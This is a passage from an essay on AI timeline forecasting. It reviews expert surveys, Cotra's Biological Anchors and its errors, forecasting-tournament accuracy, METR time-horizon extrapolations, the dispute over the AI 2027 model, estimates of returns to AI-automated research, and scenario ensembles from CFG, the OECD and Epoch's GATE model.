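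The published medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers' medians are 2035, 2045 and 2200, the middle one is 2045. But if they give probabilities of 80%, 50% and 5% for HLMI by 2045, the average is 45%, so an averaged forecast has a later median than 2045.

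Nobody can yet say whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive within the forecast ranges. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. Respondents to the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The gap between the 10% and 50% dates therefore shrank from 36 years to 20. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, an outcome the 2016 respondents considered 90% likely, but this is almost no evidence about whether the narrower range is better.

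Some of the surveys' smaller milestones are easier to check. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models could do this by about 2023. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a major unsolved mathematical problem was about 2054. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that an AI system seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm the proof. If it holds, AI reached the milestone less than two years after the survey, about 28 years before the median date. The median doesn't show how many researchers thought such an early date was possible.

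### How Biological Anchors worked

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors, estimated when AI developers would be able to afford enough compute to train a transformative AI system. The calculation had three steps:

1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. They included the brain and evolution estimates that Davidson later used. Most of the weight went to estimates between those extremes, for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Combining them gave a wide spread of possible requirements.
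2. Project how much effective compute the largest training run could use in each future year. This depends on how much developers spend, how much compute a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use it.
3. For each year, find what share of the possible requirements developers could meet. That share is the probability that transformative AI is affordable by then.

The median was in the early 2050s. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, summarised the results as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The 80% interval therefore ran from before 2036 to after 2100.

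### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Cotra's forecast, drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox compared the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She was also right on the more basic point that AI would improve mainly because developers used more effective compute.

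Her largest error was in algorithms, which she assumed would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch's figure is 200%, or a tripling. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in the physical compute used for training, that tripling made effective compute grow nearly 11-fold a year.

Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was the same image-recognition study that Davidson used, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She thought this rate was probably too fast for a transformative system, because researchers can work directly on improving a simple test score, so she assumed slower progress. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for about a third of her error. The rest came from the study itself, which measured progress on a task that had become easy. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster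 on hard tasks.

A wider range based on the evidence she cited would still have missed, because her sources gave halving times between 13 and 36 months. Tripling every year means a halving time of less than eight months.

How many years this error added to the forecast depends on how fast the other inputs grow. Suppose AGI needs ten billion times more effective compute than the largest system in 2020. If physical compute grows by 3.6 times a year, developers reach that level after about 15 years with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and 10 years with Epoch's, a difference of five years. If physical compute grows by only 1.5 times a year, they take about 34 and 15 years, a difference of 19. Cotra expected spending to grow quickly at first and more slowly later, so the error probably added between five and 19 years to her forecast.

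She also left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. When Davidson added this in 2023, the model's median moved from 2053 to 2043. The omission cannot explain why progress was already ahead of the forecast by 2025, because AI had barely begun to speed up research by then, according to Astral Codex Ten. Cotra also ignored changes in how long developers run their training, which made her estimate of physical compute somewhat too low. The post-mortem does not separately estimate how many years this shifted her forecast.

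Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's conclusion about twenty years too late. AGI has not yet arrived, so the comparison is with newer forecasts, which mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. If AGI arrives in 2040, her original median will be more than ten years off, but the date will fall within her original range. An arrival in 2028 would probably come before that range begins.

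### Short-range questions about AI

Forecasters have also made many AI forecasts that could be checked within one to three years. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists gave probabilities for both distant catastrophes and near-term events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which included four months of discussion between the two groups.

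In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published a check of the near-term forecasts. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Three other questions were about AI scores by mid-2024 on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The table shows how likely each group thought it was that AI would do as well as it did by these dates.

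| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All eight figures are below 50%, so both groups' median forecasts were too slow every time. Any result that a group thought less than 10% likely falls outside its 80% interval, so the superforecasters' intervals missed three of the four results. The specialists' intervals were wide enough to include every result except the Olympiad, which they missed narrowly.

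The institute's newer panel has had similar results. On 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the panel began forecasting its year-end value. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at about 3.1 hours. In less than three weeks, the horizon had grown by more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected over eight months. The final value for 2026 could still fall inside their ranges.

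Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, joined the same panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he published a comparison of his and other people's forecasts with the actual results. The table lists the five questions for which he says whether the result fell within his range.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far | Inside Todd's range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September 2026 | No |
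| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 | No |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (typical answer on the panel) | 5.7% | Yes |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 6 hours; range about 5 to 9 | Over 3 hours by May 2026 | On track |
| Yearly revenue rate of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 | Expected to be |

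Todd counts this as three hits and two misses, but two of the hits depend on results that were not final when he wrote. Even if the final results confirm both, five questions are too few to judge his calibration well. Someone with calibrated 80% intervals would miss at least two about a quarter of the time, if the questions were independent. If his ranges were 50% intervals, two misses would be slightly fewer than expected.

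The size of the misses is more worrying. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they had nearly reached that level by September 2026. He was still more optimistic than most of the panel. On LiveCodeBench Pro, his forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but a year before the forecast date the actual score was already 30 points higher than he had predicted.

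Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. That is reasonable for a median, but the range around it needs to include both trends. If the slow trend leads to a score of 20% and the fast one to 60%, a forecast of 30% to 50% will miss whichever is right. He also thought about improvements in percentage points when he should have used ratios. Going from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equal improvement from 10% would lead to 20%, not 12%.

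He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

### Who was closest

Superforecasters did worst in Todd's comparison, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the rate reached $100 billion in July. Experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

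The result for company leaders is the least reliable. Superforecasters and experts recorded probabilities for fixed questions, whereas company leaders mostly make remarks in interviews and essays, usually without a range. Someone has to decide afterwards which remarks to count and what they meant. For example, a leader who said that something "could" happen within six months was not clearly wrong if it takes 18 months.

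The scenario *AI 2027* also did well by this measure, though events moved somewhat more slowly than it described. But its figure of $38 billion for the leading AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 was too low, since Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the economic effects correctly while being wrong by years about AI's progress in mathematics.

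### What short-range accuracy shows about long-range skill

Tetlock's study is the most direct test of whether forecasters who do well over short periods also do well over longer ones. The nuclear specialists did better than the others over every period, including 25 years. This suggests that their knowledge, such as which governments wanted a bomb and what stood in their way, stayed useful for decades. Border specialists had no advantage at five years and did not gain one later.

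In the same study, the nuclear specialists estimated in 1997 that the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years was 11% on average, while the others said 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost identical forecasts for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record did nothing to narrow the long-range forecast. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that if there had been a nuclear attack before 2022, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else, because they had been more confident that it would not happen.

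The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between AI forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions in a tournament and their estimates of the risk of long-run catastrophe. The most accurate near-term forecasters were on both sides of the disagreement about that risk.

The recent misses are also not fully independent, because scores on MATH, MMLU, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro all rose partly due to the same advances in language models. A forecaster who underestimated those advances would get all four wrong, just as someone who failed to foresee a recession would be wrong about unemployment, house prices and car sales. Ten such misses may reflect only one or two separate mistakes.

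Even so, nearly all the misses underestimated progress, which gives people with similar views a reason to expect faster progress on similar tests over the next year or two. The misses are weaker evidence about AGI, because nobody has tested how these scores relate to its arrival. A mistake about that relationship could matter a great deal. Cotra forecast spending and chip prices well, but this could not make up for one poor estimate elsewhere in her calculation.

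Adding a fixed correction to every AI forecast would also be a mistake. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A forecaster in 1990 who had studied predictions like his would have concluded that AI researchers were far too optimistic, and would have pushed their dates later. The same correction would have made most of the near-term forecasts that researchers and superforecasters gave after 2016 less accurate.

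### Which forecasts people remember

Simon's prediction is famous because it failed clearly. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting use examples like this. People who think such forecasting is possible list a few old predictions that came true, while those who think it impossible list a few that did not. Both sides can always find enough examples because there are thousands of predictions to choose from.

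*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on Tetlock's study, praises it for assessing a whole set of forecasts instead of picking out good or bad ones. Very few AI forecasts from before 2016 can be assessed this way, because people rarely recorded all the answers to the same question.

Successful forecasts attract the same kind of attention. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw what happened. But many prominent people make confident predictions about AI every month, so a few are bound to be right about any particular surprise. Judging whether Schmidt is a good forecaster would require checking his other predictions too.

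According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper about its 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world the following year. It became well known for dates that nobody could check for decades, and most people who repeated them probably never saw the wide range around the median.

Recording every forecast in advance, as the tournament and the newer panel do, removes much of this problem, but the choice of questions still affects the results. Organisers tend to ask about well-known tests that AI systems still fail, which are also the ones AI companies most want to pass. Progress on them may therefore be faster than on less famous tasks, so a forecaster's errors on these questions could exaggerate how much they underestimate AI in general.

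## How small differences in assumptions become years

One low estimate of algorithmic progress moved Cotra's Biological Anchors forecast by between five and 19 years. Newer models of AI progress are just as sensitive to their inputs. Three calculations short enough to do by hand show why. They illustrate how far a date moves when an assumption changes and are not forecasts.

### Extending the time horizon

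If METR's time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a target is:

years to target = log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × doubling time in years

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. A forecaster might expect some milestone when AI can do tasks that take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 requires 7.4 doublings, which would take 1.8 years at 89 days per doubling and 4.2 years at 207 days.

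METR's data offer some support for both rates. The faster one comes from models released since 2024, and the slower one is close to METR's original estimate of a doubling time of about seven months. METR also gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The table also includes targets of about a month's work (167 hours) and three years' work (6,000 hours).

| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | Years at 89 days | Years at 131 days | Years at 207 days |
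|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 hours | 7.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 6,000 hours | 9.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

The longest target is 36 times the shortest, but choosing it adds only 1.3 years to the forecast at the fastest rate and 2.9 years at the slowest. The doubling time has a larger effect because it multiplies the whole answer. The starting point hardly matters, because beginning at 16 hours instead of 12 shortens the forecast by between one and three months.

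Forecasters can still disagree about the target by enough to shift their forecasts by years. When Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Those targets are 6.3 doublings apart, a gap that takes 1.5 years to cross at the fastest rate and 3.6 years at the slowest.

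More measurements of the horizon would not settle that disagreement, because METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR scored its harder tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. An AI could therefore reach a horizon of 2,000 hours on METR's tests and still be unable to do a year of a researcher's work.

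### METR's competing doubling times

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time as 162 to 223 days for 2019 to 2025, and 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023. For the 2,000-hour target, the longer series implies a wait of 3.3 to 4.5 years and the shorter one 2.2 to 3.3 years. A forecaster who uses only one of these intervals will give too narrow a range, because each covers the uncertainty in fitting a line to one period but not the uncertainty about which period is the better guide to the future.

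The faster rate may be temporary. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing power, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share. The post therefore predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It also considers the possibility that AI tools will speed up research enough to make progress even faster.

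Some of the apparent speed-up may also be measurement error. METR's original study found the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success, but commenters on the post noticed that the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly. One took this as a sign that noise had inflated the newest 50% values. A high value at the end of a short series makes the fitted line steeper, which affects every date projected from it.

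On the other hand, the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, so the speed-up is probably not just a quirk of METR's tasks. Results from later models could show whether the speed-up has lasted, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 100 days, the next takes 90, then 81, then 73. However many doublings there are, their total can never exceed:

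100 + 90 + 81 + 73 + … = 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000 days

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after a fixed period equal to ten times the first doubling time. That period is 2.4 years if the first doubling takes 89 days and 5.7 years if it takes 207 days. The wait for a 2,000-hour horizon falls from 1.8 to 1.3 years in the first case and from 4.2 to 3.1 years in the second.

It is hard to distinguish an accelerating curve from steady doubling with a short data series. For example, the horizon might grow from 45 minutes to 12 hours in four doublings that take 200, 180, 162 and 146 days. A steady curve that doubles every 172 days has the same start and end points, and in between the two are never more than about 16% apart, which ordinary measurement error could hide. From 12 hours, the steady curve takes another 3.5 years to reach 2,000 hours. The accelerating curve takes 1.9 years, and becomes infinite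 at about the time the steady one reaches 2,000 hours.

The choice between them therefore depends largely on arguments about whether growth should accelerate. *AI 2027* argued that the step from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the project's original model, adds that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon should at some point become infinite.

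Neither argument is conclusive. Long tasks may be harder for AI than for people because there are fewer examples to learn from. AI could also outperform people at tasks of every length without having an infinite horizon, because METR measures how often a system succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than a person. *AI 2027* acknowledges this. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, that doesn't mean the acceleration has already started or that 10% is the right figure.

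### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

The most detailed criticism of the *AI 2027* timelines model came in mid-2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave the accelerating curve a probability of about 40%, and gave an exponential curve a similar probability. The model fixed the speed-up at 10% per doubling, although this was one of its most important numbers.

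titotal pointed out that the date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. The starting horizon makes no difference. A Reddit user tested this by changing the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the same change would have added more than 13 years.

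The model also assumed that AI would speed up research, so even its "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

To show how little the data settled, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable numbers and fitted well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible explanation, in which superhuman coders arrive anywhere from 2026 to never. titotal did not endorse any of the six, so they show which outcomes the data allow but not how likely each one is.

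The authors answered that they preferred a second model, which relied less on the shape of the curve. It started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research skills. But titotal found that the simulations did not use the authors' published curve for RE-Bench scores. Each forecaster had instead entered a date range by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, although the curve gave a range of only about a year.

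Lifland read the critique before publication and accepted parts of it. He agreed to correct the write-up, and an updated version of the model treated the 10% as uncertain. He also confirmed that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model and, after checking it against simulations, agreed that it was unrepresentative. He still disagreed with titotal about method. The AI Futures Project defends such models as a way to make its reasoning visible, but says that many of the inputs are intuitive guesses and that nobody should trust any model completely.

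The successor model, which gave later dates, is still sensitive to the shape of the curve. When one user switched off the acceleration so that the horizon grew exponentially with effective compute, the date for an Automated Coder moved to 2042, compared with the early 2030s under the authors' own settings.

Progress since then fits the criticised curve better than METR's original trend. If the starting point is 15 minutes at 80% success in February 2025, the accelerating curve gives about 2.6 hours by April 2026, without allowing for AI speeding up research. METR's trend, which doubles every seven months, gives just under an hour. The Mythos preview, which came out that month, reached 3.1 hours. But steady doubling every 3.7 months would have produced the same result, so this is evidence of faster growth but little evidence on whether growth is accelerating.

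### Feedback from AI to AI research

The third calculation assumes that AI does the research that improves AI. Let S be the quality of AI software, starting at 1, and let it improve at the rate:

dS/dt = S^(1+k)

When k is zero, S grows by the same percentage every year. When k is positive, better software speeds up its own improvement enough that this percentage rises over time, and when k is negative, the percentage falls. The solution is S = e^t when k is zero and S = (1 − kt)^(−1/k) otherwise.

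| Years | k = −0.2 | k = 0 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

After one year, someone measuring S with an error of 20% could not reliably tell the three cases apart. If a milestone requires S to reach 1,000, it arrives after 3.7 years when k is 0.2, 6.9 years when k is zero and 14.9 years when k is −0.2. Equal changes in k therefore shift the date by unequal amounts, which is one reason forecasts often have a long tail of late dates.

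In the version that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, k is how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress minus how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Better software adds research effort because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, though they may duplicate each other's work. With k at 0.2, the extra effort more than makes up for the rising difficulty, so the growth rate rises by 15% each time S doubles, whereas with k at −0.2 it falls by 13%.

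Many papers instead give the ratio of these two quantities and call it the returns to research effort, or r. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, which is equivalent to k being above zero.

### Estimates of the feedback

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with those of earlier teams:

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
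|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency of running AI models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the language-model range lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research and get a k of 0.39. With that value, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back.

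They list several reasons the historical estimates could be wrong. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to research may have depended on it, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits, so the infinite values in the table will never occur.

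Tadepalli thinks a single r is inadequate, because it implies that enough first-year students could replace a brilliant researcher. In Tadepalli's model, AI must also become able to do a growing share of research tasks. If it doesn't, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If efficiency doesn't improve, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Acceleration continues only if the returns on both kinds of progress are above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

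The efficiency figure is barely above the threshold. It is based on the assumption that AI models become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow 2.4-fold. If efficiency improved 2.2-fold instead, r would be 0.92 and growth would eventually slow. The plausible range for efficiency gains is 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs, and 49% ended in self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability because it depends on the input ranges chosen. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains ended this way, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

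Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that it would be if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. To estimate the gain per point so far, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came with those 16 points, each point added about 9% (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4).

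That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would have added about 4%. But they think the effect of each point is growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is uncertain too. It is 15% if algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate.

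These results do not contradict Chan and colleagues, who calculate what would happen after AI takes over all the research. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but this doesn't rule out a negative k, because AI could still give research a large one-time boost.

k can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until something else limits further progress. For example, if software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no amount of AI research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

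### Limits on the range

All three calculations leave out physical and economic limits. AI companies need chips, electricity, money, data and time to run experiments, and a shortage of any of these could make the earliest dates impossible.

Researchers have measured the past growth of computing power fairly well, but nobody knows when it will slow. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that it will slow soon, as companies run into limits on chip production, energy, investment and hiring. *METR Time Horizons* projects a slowdown after about 2030, when continued growth would cost trillions of dollars. Local opposition is already having some effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. These cancellations show that building has become harder in some places, but we can't infer from them how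 much computing power companies will have in 2030.

A slowdown in compute growth could delay the dates considerably. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more compute for the rest. If compute stopped growing today and software kept improving at its present rate, the wait for a 2,000-hour horizon would rise from 1.8 to 3.9 years with the shortest doubling time, and from 4.2 to 9.1 years with the longest. The waits would be longer still if software progress also depends on growing compute, as some research on algorithms suggests.

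Experiments also need compute, and researchers don't know how much this constrains progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, companies could largely replace compute with research labour, which would let AI researchers keep making progress on a fixed supply of chips. But if small experiments aren't informative enough and researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models, compute could still hold them back. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

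The evidence for a data shortage is strongest for internet text. Chan and colleagues report that its supply is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Companies have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and coding, where models can produce their own attempts and a computer can check them. Progress in biology may depend more on slow and expensive laboratory work, so a data shortage could delay AGI without delaying an Automated Coder.

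Training time limits the most extreme curves. Chan and colleagues write that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If doublings start at 89 days and each takes 10% less time, the eleventh takes 31 days, so several doublings would have to happen during one training run. Companies might manage this by repeatedly improving an existing model or shortening the runs, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

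None of these limits sets a latest possible date. If AI companies don't reach AGI before compute growth slows, they may need many more years of gradual improvement, which extends the late end of the range. The main reason to expect a shorter wait is the number of chips companies already have. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of two million to 200 million researchers. Even the low figure would make slow progress after that point less likely, but the estimate doesn't show when AI will reach expert level.

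## How scenario ensembles represent a wide range

When small changes in assumptions can shift a forecast date by years, a forecaster can work through many sets of assumptions and report all the results. This scenario ensemble may be a few written stories, thousands of runs of one computer model, or the results of several models. The range it covers depends partly on how uncertain the future is and partly on what the forecaster chose to include.

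### A few written scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, published an unusually detailed account of how it built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. The team started with 25 parameters, each an event or condition that could change a major policy decision, then removed those it saw mainly as causes or consequences of the others. Job losses, for example, would depend largely on how autonomous AI systems had become.

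The team defined each of the nine remaining parameters as either true or false. "Automated AI R&D" is true if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another is true if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to binding restrictions on developing the most powerful models.

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team compared parameters two or three at a time and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They assumed, for instance, that the US and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could speed up AI research. Ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, and ruling out a triplet removes an eighth. CFG describes four such exclusions, which together would leave 210. The team then grouped the remaining combinations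 into about ten narratives by judging which ones had similar storylines, partly to avoid overwhelming readers.

The team wrote each narrative year by year and asked 20 experts to criticise the drafts. One draft assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. Some feedback suggested that rival states might instead settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings. The final set has five scenarios, each with two endings. The last column gives the initial growth rate the team assumed for the compute in the largest training run.

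| Scenario | Endings | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | 2.5-fold |
| Big AI | Silicon Blackmail; The Agent Economy | 3-fold |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | 3.25-fold |
| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World | 3.25-fold |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | 3.5-fold |

This set omits some plausible futures. CFG left out the case in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. CFG also assumed that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of all others while the American lead over China was less than a year. As CFG defines these conditions, both would be true if the leading developer were Chinese, which is a future some governments would want to prepare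 for.

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four broad classes of scenario that differ in the speed of progress, based on a review of the research and interviews with nine experts. To make the scenarios more concrete, it extends METR's time horizon under four different rules, starting from software tasks that take people 137 minutes and that AI completes 50% of the time.

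| Scenario | Rule | Length of software task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

These appear to be 24-hour days, since the team counts a month as 43,830 minutes. Twenty-four days would then be 576 hours of work, or about 14 ordinary working weeks.

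Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. The accelerating scenario could happen in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, but it could take until 2034 if each took 3% less. They also describe eight variants in which some abilities advance faster than others, such as one where an AI reasons well but has a poor memory.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adopts the OECD's four scenarios and treats all of them as plausible by 2030. This is weak confirmation because the two projects overlapped. Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD team interviewed, and the team thanks members of the safety report's writing group for their input.

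### Many runs of one model

A computer model can cover far more combinations of inputs than a team of writers can. Researchers choose a range for each uncertain input, draw a random value from each range, run the model and record the result. After thousands of runs, they sort the results and read off the 10th and 90th percentiles. The AI Futures Model and Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations of AI research both work this way.

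Random draws are necessary because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Trying only a low, middle and high value for each of ten inputs would take 59,049 runs.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of how AI automation could affect the world economy. It has three parts that form a loop:

1. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and do more of each.
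3. Automation raises economic output, some of which goes back into AI.

In Epoch's online version, users can choose the inputs and compare saved runs side by side. They can change how much compute full automation requires, how much more compute the last tasks to be automated need than the first, how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, and how much it costs to build data centres quickly. Automation is abrupt if the compute gap between the first and last tasks is small, and spread over many years if it is large. Users can also cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation.

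One input, ρ, describes how easily more work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. Suppose AI provides unlimited labour for a third of all tasks, while the labour on the rest stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of:

(2/3)^(1/ρ)

Epoch allows values from −5 to −0.2 for ρ, which sets how heavily tasks depend on each other. The default is −0.65. With the same amount of automation, output rises by only 8% when ρ is −5, because the tasks depend on each other so heavily. It rises 1.9-fold at the default and 7.6-fold at −0.2.

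Epoch also offers ready-made sets of inputs, including sets that use the 5th or 95th percentile of every input. The results are much more extreme than the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome, although a user could easily mistake them for those percentiles. If five inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are at or above their 95th percentiles is 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million.

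### Several models side by side

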